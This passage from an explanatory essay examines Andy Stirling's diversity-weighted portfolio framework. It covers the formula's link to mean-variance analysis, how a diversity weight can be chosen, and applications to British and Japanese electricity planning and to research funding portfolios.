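The landscape example shows what such a series looks like. If the attribute scores in Stirling's data are already weighted, as their values suggest, woodland is 4.5 units from arable land and 4.1 from grassland and meadow. Arable land is 2.2 from grassland and meadow, which are 1.4 apart. Maximising the value function then gives these portfolios:

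| δ | Arable | Grassland | Woodland | Meadow | Average performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 1.5 | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 14.6 |
| 4 | 50% | 31% | 19% | 0 | 12.7 |
| 10 | 34% | 32% | 34% | 0 | 11.3 |
| Rising without limit | 23% | 30% | 43% | 5% | 10.1 |

Woodland and meadow have almost the same performance score, but woodland enters when δ reaches about 2.3 and meadow only at about 69, because meadow differs little from grassland on the attributes used in this example. Someone who thinks flower meadows are more distinctive than that should increase meadow's disparities, and meadow would then enter at a much lower δ. The series therefore helps people find out whether they disagree about performance, difference or the importance of diversity.

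On his graph of these portfolios, Stirling marks the δ at which performance and the diversity bonus contribute equally to the total. The position of this mark depends on where the performance scale starts, so it isn't a natural compromise, although it may look like one. Adding ten points to every habitat's score would move the mark to a higher δ without changing any portfolio in the table.

In 1998 Stirling had doubts about the value function itself. He saw no strong reason to add performance and diversity rather than, say, multiply them, or to link them by a single constant. A constant δ implies that the decision maker will give up the same amount of performance for a unit of diversity whether the system works well or barely meets demand, which is hard to believe.

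He instead plotted portfolios on a graph, with diversity on one axis and performance on the other. He generated about 1,300 random portfolios of three options and found that the points formed a shape like a jellyfish, with one tentacle for each option. Each tentacle ends in a portfolio that contains a single option and so has no diversity. The useful portfolios lie along the outer edge, known as the Pareto frontier, where gaining more of either diversity or performance means losing some of the other.

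Varying δ usually finds every portfolio on the frontier between performance and diversity, even if nobody believes that value is really a sum of the two. When disparities are straight-line distances, a blend of two portfolios never has a lower D than the average of their D values, so the frontier bulges outwards and every portfolio on it is the best for some δ. Doubts about adding performance and diversity matter when someone has to choose a point on the frontier. Large interaction terms or other values of the exponents α and β can put dents in the frontier, and varying δ will then miss the portfolios in the dents.

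### What an extra unit of an option adds

Advocates often claim that their technology would contribute to diversity. The formula for D turns this claim into a calculation. Differentiating D with respect to the share of option i gives:

mᵢ = Σ dᵢⱼpⱼ

This is the average disparity between option i and the rest of the portfolio, weighted by the other options' shares. Shares must sum to one, so increasing one option's share reduces others. If the extra share is taken proportionally from the whole portfolio, D changes at a rate of mᵢ − 2D. Increasing an option's share therefore adds to diversity if its average disparity from the portfolio is greater than the average disparity between two randomly chosen units of the portfolio.

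Take a system that is half coal and half gas, with an invented disparity of 0.4 between them, so that D is 0.1. Let wind have a disparity of 0.9 from both fuels, and nuclear power a disparity of 0.8. A first percentage point of wind adds about 0.007 to D, and a first percentage point of nuclear power about 0.006. Now suppose wind has grown to 30 per cent, with coal and gas at 35 per cent each, and that wind and nuclear power have a disparity of 0.9. Another point of wind then adds about 0.0015, and a first point of nuclear power about 0.0035. Diversity is therefore a reason to choose nuclear power over wind in the system that already has plenty of wind, but not in the coal-and-gas system, where wind adds slightly more.

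In the best portfolio, rᵢ + δmᵢ is equal for every option included and no higher for any option left out. In the two-option case with δ at 0.5, the better-performing option has an average disparity of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 from the portfolio, and the worse-performing one has 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Multiplying the difference of 0.4 by δ gives 0.2, which exactly offsets the gap in performance.

An option can also leave the portfolio as δ rises. Yoshizawa and colleagues found this when they calculated portfolios from a British energy economist's judgements. Wind and tidal stream power entered early because they performed well, then dropped out when the weight on diversity became high. By then, waste, wave, geothermal and solar power had joined the mix. These differed from coal, gas and nuclear power in much the same ways as wind and tidal stream did, but more strongly.

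A strong preference for diversity can almost eliminate the best performer. Suppose that, of the three power stations on a line, the medium-sized one performs best, by 0.2, and the small and large ones perform equally well. For any δ above 0.2, the optimal share for the medium station is 0.2/δ, which is 20 per cent when δ is 1 and 5 per cent when δ is 4.

When such exits seem counter-intuitive, Yoshizawa and colleagues take them as a sign that the analyst has left out attributes that make the departing options distinctive. This may be right in a particular case, but analysts who add attributes only when a result surprises them will end up with the portfolio they expected. If one exit leads them to change the attributes, it is fairer to review those of every option.

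### Synergies, tensions and economies of scale

The full version of Stirling's diversity bonus includes the exponents α and β and a multiplier for each pair of options:

δ Σ (dᵢⱼ)^α (pᵢpⱼ)^β ιᵢⱼ

The multiplier, ι (iota), is 1 for a pair that does not interact, above 1 for a pair that works well together and below 1 for one that works badly together. In the 1998 illustration, gas and wind have a multiplier of 4/3 because gas turbines can change output quickly when the wind drops, while nuclear power and wind have one of 2/3 because reactors respond slowly. In the landscape example, woodland and grassland have a multiplier of 1.2. Without it, woodland would enter at a δ of about 2.5 instead of 2.3.

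Stirling also proposes using the multiplier for contact between options, such as firms that exchange ideas. This suits the case for diversity as a source of innovation, but it works less well for operational synergy. If gas turbines make wind power cheaper to run, even a planner who places no value on diversity should count the saving, but the multiplier has no effect when δ is zero. The multiplier also can't represent a pair that does real harm. A multiplier of 2/3, for example, shrinks the bonus for pairing nuclear and wind power but leaves it positive. An analyst could avoid both problems by adding operational effects to the performance part of the function as a separate term, Σ eᵢⱼpᵢpⱼ, where eᵢⱼ can be negative.

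An option's performance may also depend on its own share. The best sites for wind farms are limited, so the hundredth wind farm will probably perform worse than the first. Stirling handles this by dividing an option into tranches (successive blocks, each with its own score and upper limit). Tranches of the same technology can have a disparity of zero, so dividing an option does not make the system look more diverse.

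Scoring each tranche separately works when performance gets worse with scale. If performance improves with scale, as when factories learn to make solar panels more cheaply, the later tranches score better, and the calculation will select them without the expensive early ones that have to come first. The analyst then has to make the option's score depend on its total share. There may be several portfolios that no small change can improve, and the analyst must compare them to find the best.

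### The link with portfolio variance

Stirling developed his method as an alternative to mean-variance analysis, but the two have nearly the same mathematical structure. The connection appears if the disparity between two options is the variance of the difference between their returns:

dᵢⱼ = Var(Rᵢ − Rⱼ) = σᵢ² + σⱼ² − 2σᵢⱼ

Here σᵢ² is the variance of option i's return and σᵢⱼ is the covariance of the two returns. Two options whose returns always move together by the same amount have a disparity of zero. The proof takes three steps:

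1. Put this disparity into the formula for D. Summing over all pairs in both orders and halving the result gives D = ½ ΣΣ pᵢpⱼ(σᵢ² + σⱼ² − 2σᵢⱼ).
2. The shares sum to one, so the terms in σᵢ² and in σⱼ² each add up to Σ pᵢσᵢ², the share-weighted average variance of the options.
3. The remaining double sum, ΣΣ pᵢpⱼσᵢⱼ, is the variance of the whole portfolio.

Therefore:

D = Σ pᵢσᵢ² − portfolio variance

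D is the amount of variance that diversification removes. For two options with standard deviations of 20 percentage points, a correlation of 0.5 and equal shares, the disparity is 400 and D is 100. The average variance is 400, so the portfolio's variance is 400 − 100 = 300, which matches the usual formula.

An investor in mean-variance analysis maximises expected return minus λ/2 times the portfolio's variance, where λ is the investor's aversion to risk. Replacing the portfolio's variance with the average variance minus D turns this into:

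Σ pᵢ(μᵢ − (λ/2)σᵢ²) + (λ/2)D

Here μᵢ is option i's expected return. The expression has the same form as Stirling's value function, with the performance score equal to the expected return minus a penalty for the option's own variance, and δ equal to λ/2.

Finance researchers have published this connection using Rao's version of the formula. Carmichael, Koumou and Moran (2015) show that Rao's measure can encompass portfolio variance and the utility function of Harry Markowitz, who founded mean-variance analysis. It can also encompass the "diversification return", the extra growth that comes from holding a mix. *An Optimization Study of Diversification Return Portfolios* (2023) uses this point too. The identity also holds in ecology. *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) notes that if disparities are squared distances between species' traits,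 Rao's measure is twice the variance of traits in the community. Since D is half of Rao's measure, it equals that variance.

### What Stirling changes

Stirling's method differs from mean-variance analysis mainly in deriving disparities from the attributes of the options. Mean-variance analysis derives them from past or expected movements of returns, which Stirling distrusts for new technologies.

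Mean-variance analysis also differs in using a single parameter, λ, to set both the penalty for an option's own variance and the reward for diversification. *The RQE-CAPM*, which applies the Rao form of Markowitz's function to asset prices, finds that the standard pricing model implicitly assumes a balance between aversion to total risk and preference for diversification. Stirling's δ, by contrast, is independent of the performance scores, so a decision maker can raise the reward for diversity without penalising unreliable options more heavily.

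This freedom can lead to poor choices. Suppose one technology's return has a standard deviation of 10 points, another's has 30, and the two are uncorrelated. D is highest when each has half the portfolio, which gives a variance of 250. Holding only the steadier technology gives a variance of 100, and the minimum, 90, comes from holding 90 per cent of it. Maximising D makes the portfolio riskier than holding the steadier technology alone, because an erratic option differs greatly from a steady one. Stirling's attributes need not measure volatility, but an unreliable technology may well differ markedly from the others on them. Anyone using a high δ should therefore include reliability among the performance criteria and check that its weight is large enough.

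The shared structure also makes Stirling's method sensitive to errors in much the same way as mean-variance analysis. Suppose two options perform equally well and have a disparity of only 0.02. With δ at 0.5, each should have half the portfolio. If the analyst overestimates one option's score by 0.01, that option receives the whole portfolio. The mistake does little harm, as with the two almost identical assets in the stock-market example.

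Planners can also use the link to carry out the check that follows from the coherence arguments, by translating disparities into beliefs about which options will do badly together. Isaac Schoenberg proved in the 1930s that for any set of points there is another set whose squared distances equal the distances between the original points. Disparities based on straight-line distances therefore correspond to at least one possible pattern of returns, and can fit more than one.

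A planner can express such beliefs as correlations by assuming that all the options are equally variable and that a disparity of 1 means no correlation. The correlation between two options is then 1 − d, where d is their disparity. For the three invented power stations compared by size and building time, this gives correlations of 0.21 for coal and gas, 0 for coal and wind, and 0.65 for gas and wind. The last figure looks too high, because a gas shortage would not reduce wind output, so the planner should include fuel among the attributes.

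### What could justify a value of δ?

In mean-variance analysis, an adviser can estimate λ by asking an investor to choose between gambles with known odds. Under ignorance the odds are unknown, and the value of protection depends on how common and how severe surprises will be. Suppose a planner thinks that each technology could fail completely, independently of the others, with the same probability q. The variance of the difference between two technologies is then 2q(1 − q), so the reward for spreading resources is proportional to q(1 − q). If the planner cannot say whether q is nearer 1 per cent or 10 per cent, the appropriate reward could vary by a factor of nine. Knowing more about the planner's attitude to risk would not narrow that range.

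Stirling replies that δ records a judgement. Yoshizawa and colleagues define it as the subjective priority someone gives to diversity relative to performance. On this view, δ has no correct value, just as there is no correct weight for landscape or jobs. People who divide a budget already make such a judgement, and writing it down lets others question it.

δ is only partly like a weight on landscape, which expresses what someone cares about. By Stirling's account, a low δ may mean either that a person is confident in the performance scores or that she cares more about performance than about the benefits of diversity. Confidence is a belief and can be mistaken. If planners in a field have often been surprised, their record is evidence against a low δ based on confidence, though it does not show what the right value is.

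A single δ also has to cover all of Stirling's reasons for wanting diversity, and these can require different disparities. Having two designs of wind turbine from rival firms may greatly reduce the risk of lock-in to one manufacturer but give no protection against a windless month. If the reasons require different disparities, the analyst should run the calculation separately for each reason, with its own disparities and its own δ.

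A practical way to elicit the judgement is to rearrange the two-option formula as δ = g/(d(2p − 1)). Someone who accepts the gap of 0.2 and the disparity of 0.8 and would give the better option 75 per cent of the portfolio has a δ of 0.5. If her choice in another case, with the same scales, implies a δ of 5, she can ask herself why. The calculation also works for an existing portfolio, provided that diversity is the only reason for including the weaker option. It can show whether someone's choices are consistent, but not whether she gives up too much performance for diversity.

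Some conclusions hold for any value of δ. In the two-option case, the worse option should never receive more than half, however strong the preference for diversity. In the landscape example, meadow never receives more than about 5 per cent. These limits depend on the scores and disparities, but they rule out many portfolios even if people disagree about how much diversity matters.

Advocates could also exploit the range of results, because all four habitats appear in the portfolio when δ is high enough. A supporter of meadows could present the portfolio for a δ of 100 as optimal, which would be true for someone with that extreme preference. Asking participants to state a range for δ before they see the portfolios would make this harder.

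### Using both methods together

The two methods can also be used together. Shimon Awerbuch, an economist who applied portfolio theory to energy, wrote the chapter "Full-Spectrum Portfolio and Diversity Analysis of Energy Technologies" with Stirling, Jaap Jansen and Luuk Beurskens for the book *Managing Enterprise Risk* (2006). Stirling's involvement suggests that he accepts covariance as an account of some risks but objects to treating it as a complete account of what can go wrong.

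A natural approach is to use covariances for quantities with long records, such as fuel prices, and disparities for surprises that no record covers. The planner then maximises expected return minus λ/2 times the portfolio's variance, plus δD, where D is calculated from disparities based on attributes.

Suppose two technologies have expected returns of 8 and 6 per cent, uncorrelated returns and standard deviations of 20 percentage points. With returns written as fractions and λ at 2, mean-variance analysis allocates 62.5 per cent of the portfolio to the technology with the higher expected return. If δ times their disparity is 0.12, adding the diversity term reduces this share to 55 per cent. For each pair of options, the combined method adds λ/2 times the variance of the difference in returns to δ times the disparity. It is therefore equivalent to Stirling's function in which part of each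 disparity is measured and the rest is judged.

The planner now has to choose λ as well as δ, and must avoid counting the same protection twice. When coal and gas prices move separately, the covariance of the plants' costs already reflects much of the benefit of using both fuels. If the planner also lists fuel as an attribute, that benefit is counted again. Leaving fuel out would avoid this, but it would ignore the protection that a different fuel gives against an embargo or a technical fault with no precedent in the price records. A reasonable compromise is to keep fuel as an attribute with a reduced weight, and to report how the portfolio changes when that weight is zero.

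## What has the framework shown about electricity systems?

Stirling and others have applied the framework to electricity supply in Britain and Japan. The early applications used the Shannon index. Later ones used the full method, with performance scores, disparities and a diversity weight. One of these later applications involved energy specialists in both countries.

### The price of diversity in Britain

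In the 1994 article, Stirling used the Shannon index to estimate what the government was implicitly willing to pay for diversity. Suppose, as an invented example, that a country gets half its electricity from coal and half from gas. The government then moves a tenth of the total, taken equally from both, to nuclear power, which costs £10 more per megawatt-hour. The average cost rises by £1 per megawatt-hour and the index rises from 0.69 to 0.95, so the government is paying about £3.90 for each unit of the index. If wind power cost only £8 more than coal and gas, the same gain in diversity would cost about £3.10 per unit, so diversity would be no reason to choose nuclear power over wind.

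The index ignores disparity, so adding coal from a different country, counted as a separate option, would raise the index as much as adding nuclear power, and probably at a much lower price.

*Energy Policy*, which had published Stirling's article, printed a reply to it in January 1995. A bibliographic database attributes the reply to Rachel Western, but this is uncertain.

The Nuclear Review also ended in 1995. Earl Ferrers told the House of Lords that it had found no compelling reason to think the market would provide too little diversity (Hansard, 1995). The government therefore saw no case for publicly supporting new nuclear stations on diversity grounds. Yoshizawa and colleagues trace the government's analysis of diversity then to forerunners of their own method. But Ferrers's answer relied on confidence in markets and gave no measured price for diversity, so it is weak evidence that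 the index changed the decision.

Officials continued to use such indices. Grubb and colleagues cite a 2003 government technical paper that used one to show that British electricity had become more diverse over recent decades, and by 2008 the Shannon index was among the government's official energy indicators. But Sharp found, in a University of Sussex thesis on carbon capture, that policymakers and researchers had paid relatively little attention to what diversity means or what it contributes to other policy goals.

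### Diversity in low-carbon scenarios

Grubb and colleagues asked whether cutting carbon emissions would make British electricity more or less diverse. They used three scenarios that consultants had modelled for the government: one that continued current trends, one with strong environmental concern and one with weak concern. For each scenario, the model gave the mix of fuels under carbon dioxide cuts of zero to 70 per cent from the 2000 level. Grubb and colleagues concentrated on the cases with no cut and a 60 per cent cut, and used a 45 per cent cut as a check.

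They measured the diversity of each mix with the Shannon index and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which gave consistent results. As a rough guide, they took a Shannon score below 1 to mean that a system depends on one or two sources, and a score above 2 to mean that it has many sources and none dominates. Low-carbon goals were associated with greater long-term diversity in every case.

This result makes sense for a country that was moving rapidly towards gas, because a limit on carbon adds other sources to the mix. It would not hold for every way of cutting emissions. A system with 95 per cent nuclear power and 5 per cent wind emits very little carbon but has a Shannon score of only 0.20. The score also depends on how an analyst groups the sources into categories, so Grubb and colleagues tested how much their results changed with different categories.

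They examined the reliability of wind power separately because a diversity index does not measure it, and a diverse system can still run short of electricity on a cold, still evening. Over the long term, a typical British wind farm produces about 30 per cent of its maximum output. When wind is a small part of the system, 1,000 megawatts of wind capacity can replace roughly 300 megawatts of conventional capacity without making supply less reliable. That figure falls as wind's share grows, but the studies they review still find that wind makes a worthwhile contribution when it supplies up to about a fifth of British electricity.

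### Demonstrations of the full method

Stirling ends the 1998 paper by applying his formula to ten British electricity options: coal, oil, gas, nuclear, wind, hydro, solar, tide and wave, biomass and waste, and geothermal power. He scores each option's performance as low, medium or high on cost, environment, security of supply, economic development and industrial merit. He bases the disparities between options on five other attributes: plant size, the form of the energy source, the type of technology, political popularity, and whether the plant can go where the grid needs strengthening. He also limits how much each option can supply, allowing at most 7 per cent for wind, 4 per cent for hydro and 75 per cent for nuclear power.

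A computer then generated random portfolios and kept those on the frontier between performance and diversity. In the portfolios it kept, nuclear power never supplied more than all the renewables together, and it appeared only when hydro, wind and biomass had reached their limits. Stirling warns against drawing conclusions about real British policy from these results, because the inputs are hypothetical.

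His inputs explain much of the result. With the weights he gives, and with low, medium and high counting as 1, 2 and 4, nuclear power has a total performance score of 13, the lowest of the ten options. Gas scores 28 and wind 32. Nuclear power could then enter the mix only through its contribution to diversity, which the suggested coding of energy sources reduces. The coding gives fossil fuels a value of 1, nuclear power 0 and renewables −1, putting nuclear power halfway between the other two. As with the medium-sized power station in the earlier example, the formula gives less credit to an option in the middle. Three separate yes-or-no attributes would have made the three sources equally different from one another.

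The table of inputs also appears to contain a mistake. Solar power has a "high" performance score on all five criteria, including cost, so no choice of weights could rank another option above it. Yet Stirling concludes that there is no good reason to add much solar power until the best hydro, wind and biomass sites are in use. An advantage of the method is that the inputs fit on one page, so critics can find such problems.

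Stirling then presents a "political sensitivity map" of 81 electricity mixes, produced by different weights on cost, air pollution, land use, radioactive pollution and diversity. When diversity has no weight, each option supplies all the electricity under at least one set of priorities. Nuclear power takes a very high share when land use outweighs other environmental concerns. Fossil fuels dominate only when cost matters much more than the environment, or when someone doubts the importance of air pollution and wants little diversity. Renewables, which supplied less than 3 per cent of British electricity at the time, dominate as many of the 81 mixes as fossil fuels do.

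Stirling suggests that a map like this, if it recorded real people's views, would make it hard to justify favouring nuclear power over renewables. But he chose the 81 combinations himself, so the number of combinations that favour an option does not show how many people would favour it.

The energy example in the 2007 paper is larger but measures performance more narrowly. In the annex, Stirling scores 29 options on nine criteria, including carbon emissions, land use and public acceptability, but gives weight only to engineering cost. If diversity has no weight either, existing nuclear, hydro and wind stations come first, but they can supply only 5 per cent of the total. Four types of coal and gas station tie for the next-best cost score and can supply the other 95 per cent in any combination within their individual limits, such as 20 per cent for existing coal stations.

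Giving carbon emissions the same weight as cost, while keeping the annex's own scores and limits, removes fossil fuels from this mix. Nuclear supplies between 46 and 63 per cent, and renewables and waste supply the rest. The example is therefore useful for learning how to enter limits, divide a technology into blocks and describe disparities, but it is not a recommendation for British electricity. Readers can replace the zeros with their own priorities and recalculate.

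### Nine specialists in Britain and Japan

Yoshizawa and colleagues ran the first study to use real people's judgements. In November and December 2007 they interviewed four specialists in Britain and five in Japan, choosing them to cover a range of employers and expertise. Each interview lasted one to three hours.

Participants first appraised the options using multicriteria mapping. They started with a common list of technologies, added others if they wished, and chose their own criteria. They gave each option a pessimistic and an optimistic score on each criterion. They then weighted the criteria by asking how much the gap between the best and worst options on each one mattered. In the researchers' worked example, a specialist gives public health twice the weight of worker safety after noticing that the options differ much more on health. The researchers supplied published data on costs,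 emissions and other matters, but participants could overrule them.

The software then calculated a series of portfolios, ranging from the best-performing to the most diverse. Participants could limit the share of any option or group of options.

| Participant | Criteria with most weight | Best-performing options |
|---|---|---|
| British energy economist | Cost | Wind and hydro |
| British research director | Cost | Gas from British waters |
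| Former British energy executive | Climate impact and speed of implementation | Hydro |
| British utility executive | Cost and climate impact | Nuclear |
| Japanese energy policy academic | Cost | Waste, closely followed by wind, hydro and biomass |
| Executive at a Japanese public research institute | Available supplies | Liquefied natural gas |
| Director of a Japanese private research institute | Cost, environmental impact and limits on resources | Solar, wind, geothermal and biomass |
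| Japanese energy engineer | Cost | Coal and nuclear |
| Japanese ministry councillor | Environmental impact | Solar and wind |

The participants used between 5 and 14 criteria and disagreed strongly about their importance. The Japanese policy academic gave cost about 45 per cent of the total weight, while the former British executive gave it 7 per cent. These percentages are only roughly comparable, since each person was weighing a different gap between best and worst.

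The portfolios differed just as much. With little weight on diversity, the utility executive's mix was 95 per cent nuclear power and 5 per cent fuel cells. The Japanese private institute director's mix was mainly renewables, and solar panels kept the largest share regardless of the weight on diversity.

Limits on how much each option could contribute sometimes mattered more than the scores. The British energy economist rated wind and hydro highest, but gas and coal with carbon capture made up most of the performance-oriented mix because the better options soon reached their limits. The ministry councillor set limits that added up to almost exactly the whole system, so the mix hardly changed with the weight on diversity. The councillor also rejected diversity as an end in itself, arguing that Japan needed many energy sources to meet its environmental commitments.

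### Where the disparities came from

The interviews give only indirect evidence of how people judge disparity, because Yoshizawa and colleagues usually calculated how different the technologies were instead of asking participants. The software they used compared the technologies' performance scores after removing differences in overall performance. Suppose one option scores 8 on cost and 4 on environmental impact, and another scores 4 and 2. Both get two thirds of their total from cost, so with equal weights the calculation treats them as identical, even if one burns gas and the other uses tidal power.

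Participants could add attributes to correct this, but few did. Many people had difficulty separating how different two options are from how well they perform, which is a problem because the method gives the two separate roles.

Three of the five Japanese participants were surprised that their portfolios left out gas. In two, it dropped out as the weight on diversity rose, and it never entered the third, the energy engineer's. All three thought of gas as distinctive, but their performance scores did not reflect this. The engineer had used only five criteria, which left few ways for gas to stand out.

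Yoshizawa and colleagues blame missing attributes, as they did when wind and tidal stream power dropped out of the British economist's portfolios, but they did not add any in the pilot. The calculated disparities therefore did not always represent the participants' views. The participants noticed this in these three cases, but they might not have noticed an equally wrong disparity for a technology they knew less well.

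### What the participants agreed on

To compare the disparities, the researchers drew a tree diagram for each participant, joining the most similar options first. Most of the trees had two main branches, one for renewables and one for conventional sources (fossil fuels and nuclear power). However, three Japanese participants' scores placed hydro with the conventional sources, and some British participants' scores did the same with biomass. The former British executive's tree separated coal, oil and ordinary gas power stations from a group containing nuclear power and stations with carbon capture.

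In all nine trees, the renewables differed from one another at least as much as coal, oil and gas did. Yoshizawa and colleagues conclude that statistics that list coal, oil and gas separately but group all renewables together seriously understate how much renewables can add to diversity. The similarity between the trees is the pilot's most useful finding, because it held for people who disagreed about almost everything else, including an executive who strongly preferred nuclear power.

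The finding supports a narrower conclusion than the researchers draw from it. The disparities came from performance scores, so they show that wind, hydro, biomass and solar power differ widely in matters such as cost, land use and public acceptance, but not that these sources would fail at different times. The finding is still a good reason to list the renewables separately and let people argue about the differences between them.

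The former executive's tree also placed the options about twice as far apart overall as the utility executive's did. Someone whose disparities are all half as large as another person's needs twice the diversity weight, δ, to reach the same portfolio. Two people who choose the same δ may therefore be asking for quite different amounts of diversification.

Yoshizawa and colleagues also used a statistical method to place the nine people on a two-dimensional map according to their portfolios. The map clearly separated the British and Japanese participants, whatever weight was given to diversity. The British portfolios leaned towards gas and wind, and the Japanese ones towards coal, nuclear power and hydro. The countries differ in resources and policy, but the exercise itself may have contributed to the gap. The analysis listed gas and liquefied natural gas as separate options, and the Japanese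 participants finished much faster and discarded many of the suggested criteria. With only nine people and 18 categories of option, the pattern is tentative.

On the map's other dimension, the participants moved closer together as diversity gained weight. The researchers take this as some support for Stirling's claim that diversity can accommodate people with conflicting values. But the formula produces much of this convergence automatically. In the earlier two-option example, two people with opposite favourites each put everything into their own choice when diversity has no weight, but only 62.5 per cent when δ is 1. Neither has changed their mind about the technologies. The compromise will satisfy them only if they both care that much about diversity, and the ministry councillor's answer shows that not everyone does.

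### How stable were the portfolios?

The researchers tested the effect of uncertain inputs mainly on the British energy economist's results. When they gave coal with carbon capture the economist's most pessimistic score instead of the middle one, it dropped out of every portfolio and biomass replaced it. Using the pessimistic cost scores for all technologies at once made little difference, because most technologies' scores worsened together.

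Changing the weight on cost had a larger effect. The researchers varied it over a tenfold range by dividing and multiplying its original value by about 3.2. Coal with carbon capture dominated the performance-oriented portfolios at the low end of the range, and ordinary gas power stations dominated them at the high end.

Yoshizawa and colleagues report that results typically differed more between people than they did when one person's inputs were varied. If this is right, a study that interviews one expert and tests a wide range of inputs will still miss much of the disagreement. However, the published tests cover only one participant, and two of the changes to that person's inputs replaced the leading technology.

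### Have more diverse systems coped better with surprises?

The pilot showed that busy specialists can state their judgements in a form others can inspect and compare. A reader can see, for example, that the former executive and the Japanese policy academic disagreed about both the importance of cost and particular technologies. None of the applications described here tests whether electricity systems with a higher D withstood unexpected events better than those with a lower D. They calculate which portfolios people should choose given their judgements, and a portfolio consistent with those judgements can still protect poorly against such events.

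The R Street Institute's policy brief *Why risk and reliability matter more than fuel diversity* challenges the common assumption that a diverse electricity supply is inherently good. It also notes that American supply had become more diverse over the previous 15 years, despite concern about the decline of coal and nuclear power.

A test would have to consider events like those in Japan, where nuclear power had supplied roughly a quarter of the country's electricity. The Fukushima Daiichi accident, a little over three years after the interviews, led to a nationwide shutdown, and by May 2012 every reactor was offline. A country with the utility executive's mix would have lost 95 per cent of its supply in a similar shutdown, which supports avoiding heavy dependence on one source.

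The Japanese case is less favourable to the disparities in the pilot. Japan replaced much of the lost output by burning more imported gas, which it could do because its gas stations had spare capacity. Gas had dropped out of two Japanese participants' high-diversity portfolios and never entered a third. D depends on the share each option supplies and does not account for how quickly each could supply more. The case suggests that spare capacity may protect a system as much as an even spread does, though a single case chosen with hindsight cannot establish this.

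For a proper test, researchers would calculate D for many countries or regions at a past date, using attributes that planners had recorded by then. They would then measure how much output each system lost, and how far prices rose, in later events that the planners had not foreseen. They would need to allow for spare capacity, links to neighbouring grids and national wealth, and should compare D with simpler measures, such as the Shannon index and the share of the largest source. If D predicted losses no better than the largest share did, scoring disparities would not have helped protect the systems, although it might still help people understand their disagreements.

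## What has the framework shown about research portfolios?

A research funder faces much the same problem as an electricity planner, but with more options and less idea of which will work. But research leaves a detailed public record. Papers cite earlier papers and appear in journals with known subjects, so an analyst doesn't need specialists' scores to estimate how a laboratory, a funder or a whole field divides its effort.

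To calculate D, the analyst sorts papers or grants into options, which are either disciplines from an existing list or topics that software finds in the texts. An option's share is its fraction of the papers or of the money. The disparity between two options is measured by how little their citations or vocabulary overlap.

A portfolio's measured diversity can depend on whether a funder counts money or papers. Suppose a funder spends £80 million on vaccine trials and £20 million on laboratory studies of the same virus, and each area produces 100 papers. The product of the two shares is 0.16 by money and 0.25 by papers, so D is about 56% higher when counting papers.

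### Five projects on molecular motors

In 2007 Alan Porter and colleagues used a score for how widely researchers draw on different disciplines, which Rafols and Meyer recognised as a version of Stirling's formula. Rafols and Meyer applied it to biomolecular motors, proteins that produce movement inside cells. They interviewed Japanese researchers about five projects and then analysed 12 articles from those projects:

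1. They listed each article's references, and then the references of those references. An article had 30 references on average, which led to about 1,290 second-level references.
2. They used the journal of each second-level reference to assign it to a subject category, such as biophysics or cell biology. This worked for about 95 per cent of them.
3. They took each category's fraction of the total as its share.
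4. They compared what the categories cite. The similarity of two categories is the cosine of the angle between their citation patterns, and the disparity is one minus the similarity.
5. They put the shares and disparities into the formula.

The cosine in step 4 is 1 if two categories cite the same fields in the same proportions, and 0 if they cite no field in common. For example, if one category cites physics three times for every citation to biology and another does the reverse, the cosine is (3 × 1 + 1 × 3)/(√10 × √10) = 0.6, so the disparity is 0.4.

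The scores, which are twice Stirling's D, ranged from 0.14 to 0.27. In effective numbers, the most diverse article drew on the equivalent of only about 1.4 wholly unrelated disciplines. All 12 articles relied mainly on biochemistry, cell biology and biophysics, which cite similar work.

Rafols and Meyer doubted some of these results. The two highest scores belonged to articles from one group of biophysicists, whose references included more physics and chemistry, but they had found no sign in the interviews that this group was more interdisciplinary than the others. In addition, almost a quarter of the second-level references were in multidisciplinary journals, a category that doesn't identify a paper's discipline.

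They therefore added a second measure, coherence, which is how much an article's references overlap, on average, in the sources they cite. Low coherence suggests that the article connects bodies of work that had little to do with each other.

| Article | Diversity | Coherence | What the project did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funatsu 1995 | 0.27 | 0.054 | Brought outside expertise in microscopy into motor research |
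| Noji 1997 | 0.15 | 0.024 | Joined research on linear motors with research on how cells produce energy |
| Tomishige 2002 | 0.15 | 0.113 | Continued an established line of work on motors |

Noji's and Tomishige's articles have the same diversity score, but only Noji's brought together two research communities. In the network of Noji's references, a single review article with more than 300 references connected the two literatures. Both literatures included biochemistry, biophysics and cell biology, so sorting their papers by discipline could not separate them. The formula cannot correct for divisions hidden inside a category in this way. The study covered only 12 articles, so it shows that this problem occurs but not how common it is.

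### Why financial theory fits public research badly

In *Research Portfolio Analysis in Science Policy*, Wallace and Rafols (2015) asked whether funders could manage research as investors manage shares. Financial theory requires returns measured in a single unit and an estimate of how much they vary. But public research on viruses could lead to a vaccine, a drug, better diagnosis or, after a laboratory accident, an outbreak. Nobody has reliable probabilities for these outcomes, and people disagree about how much each one matters. In Stirling's terms, the funder faces both strict uncertainty and ambiguity, a combination that Wallace and Rafols place close to ignorance.

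They use this to give two reasons for diversifying. A funder can support several vaccine designs because any one might fail, and it can support hygiene and disease surveillance alongside vaccines because people value different outcomes. Measuring disparity for the first reason means comparing how the lines of research could fail, while the second requires comparing what they would achieve. A single set of citation distances is unlikely to represent both.

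Wallace and Rafols also give reasons not to diversify. Funders sometimes need duplication, either to check a result or to explore slightly different routes to the same goal. An organisation that specialises may find it easier to collaborate and to develop techniques that others can use. Diversifying one organisation also may not help the research system as a whole. Suppose two equally large funders can each support two approaches with a disparity of 1. If each splits its money equally between them, D is 0.25 for each funder and for the two combined. If each supports a different approach, D is zero for each funder but still 0.25 for the two combined. A funder should therefore look at what others support before using its own D as a reason to change course.

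D also does not measure relevance. Wallace and Rafols remark that research on mosquitoes is more likely than research on asteroids to help against malaria. Yet asteroid research would add more to the diversity of a malaria programme, because it has almost nothing in common with the rest. Stirling's value function can exclude asteroid research through a low performance score, but somebody has to supply that score because citation data do not contain it. Rafols (2018) warns that analysts struggle to identify outcomes or social needs from text, and that publication databases cover some research poorly.

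In a 2019 study of rice research, Tommaso Ciarli and Rafols examined relevance separately from diversity. They compared the topics each country's researchers published on between 1983 and 2012 with indicators of what that country needed from rice. National needs explained research priorities only to a limited extent, and there were important mismatches over nutrition and consumption. A country could correct such a mismatch without making its research more diverse, or the reverse.

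Wallace and Rafols think portfolio analysis works best at a middle scale, such as research on one social problem. Expert reviewers can judge the science directly when there are only a few closely related projects, while the connections between projects become too hard to measure across a whole country's research.

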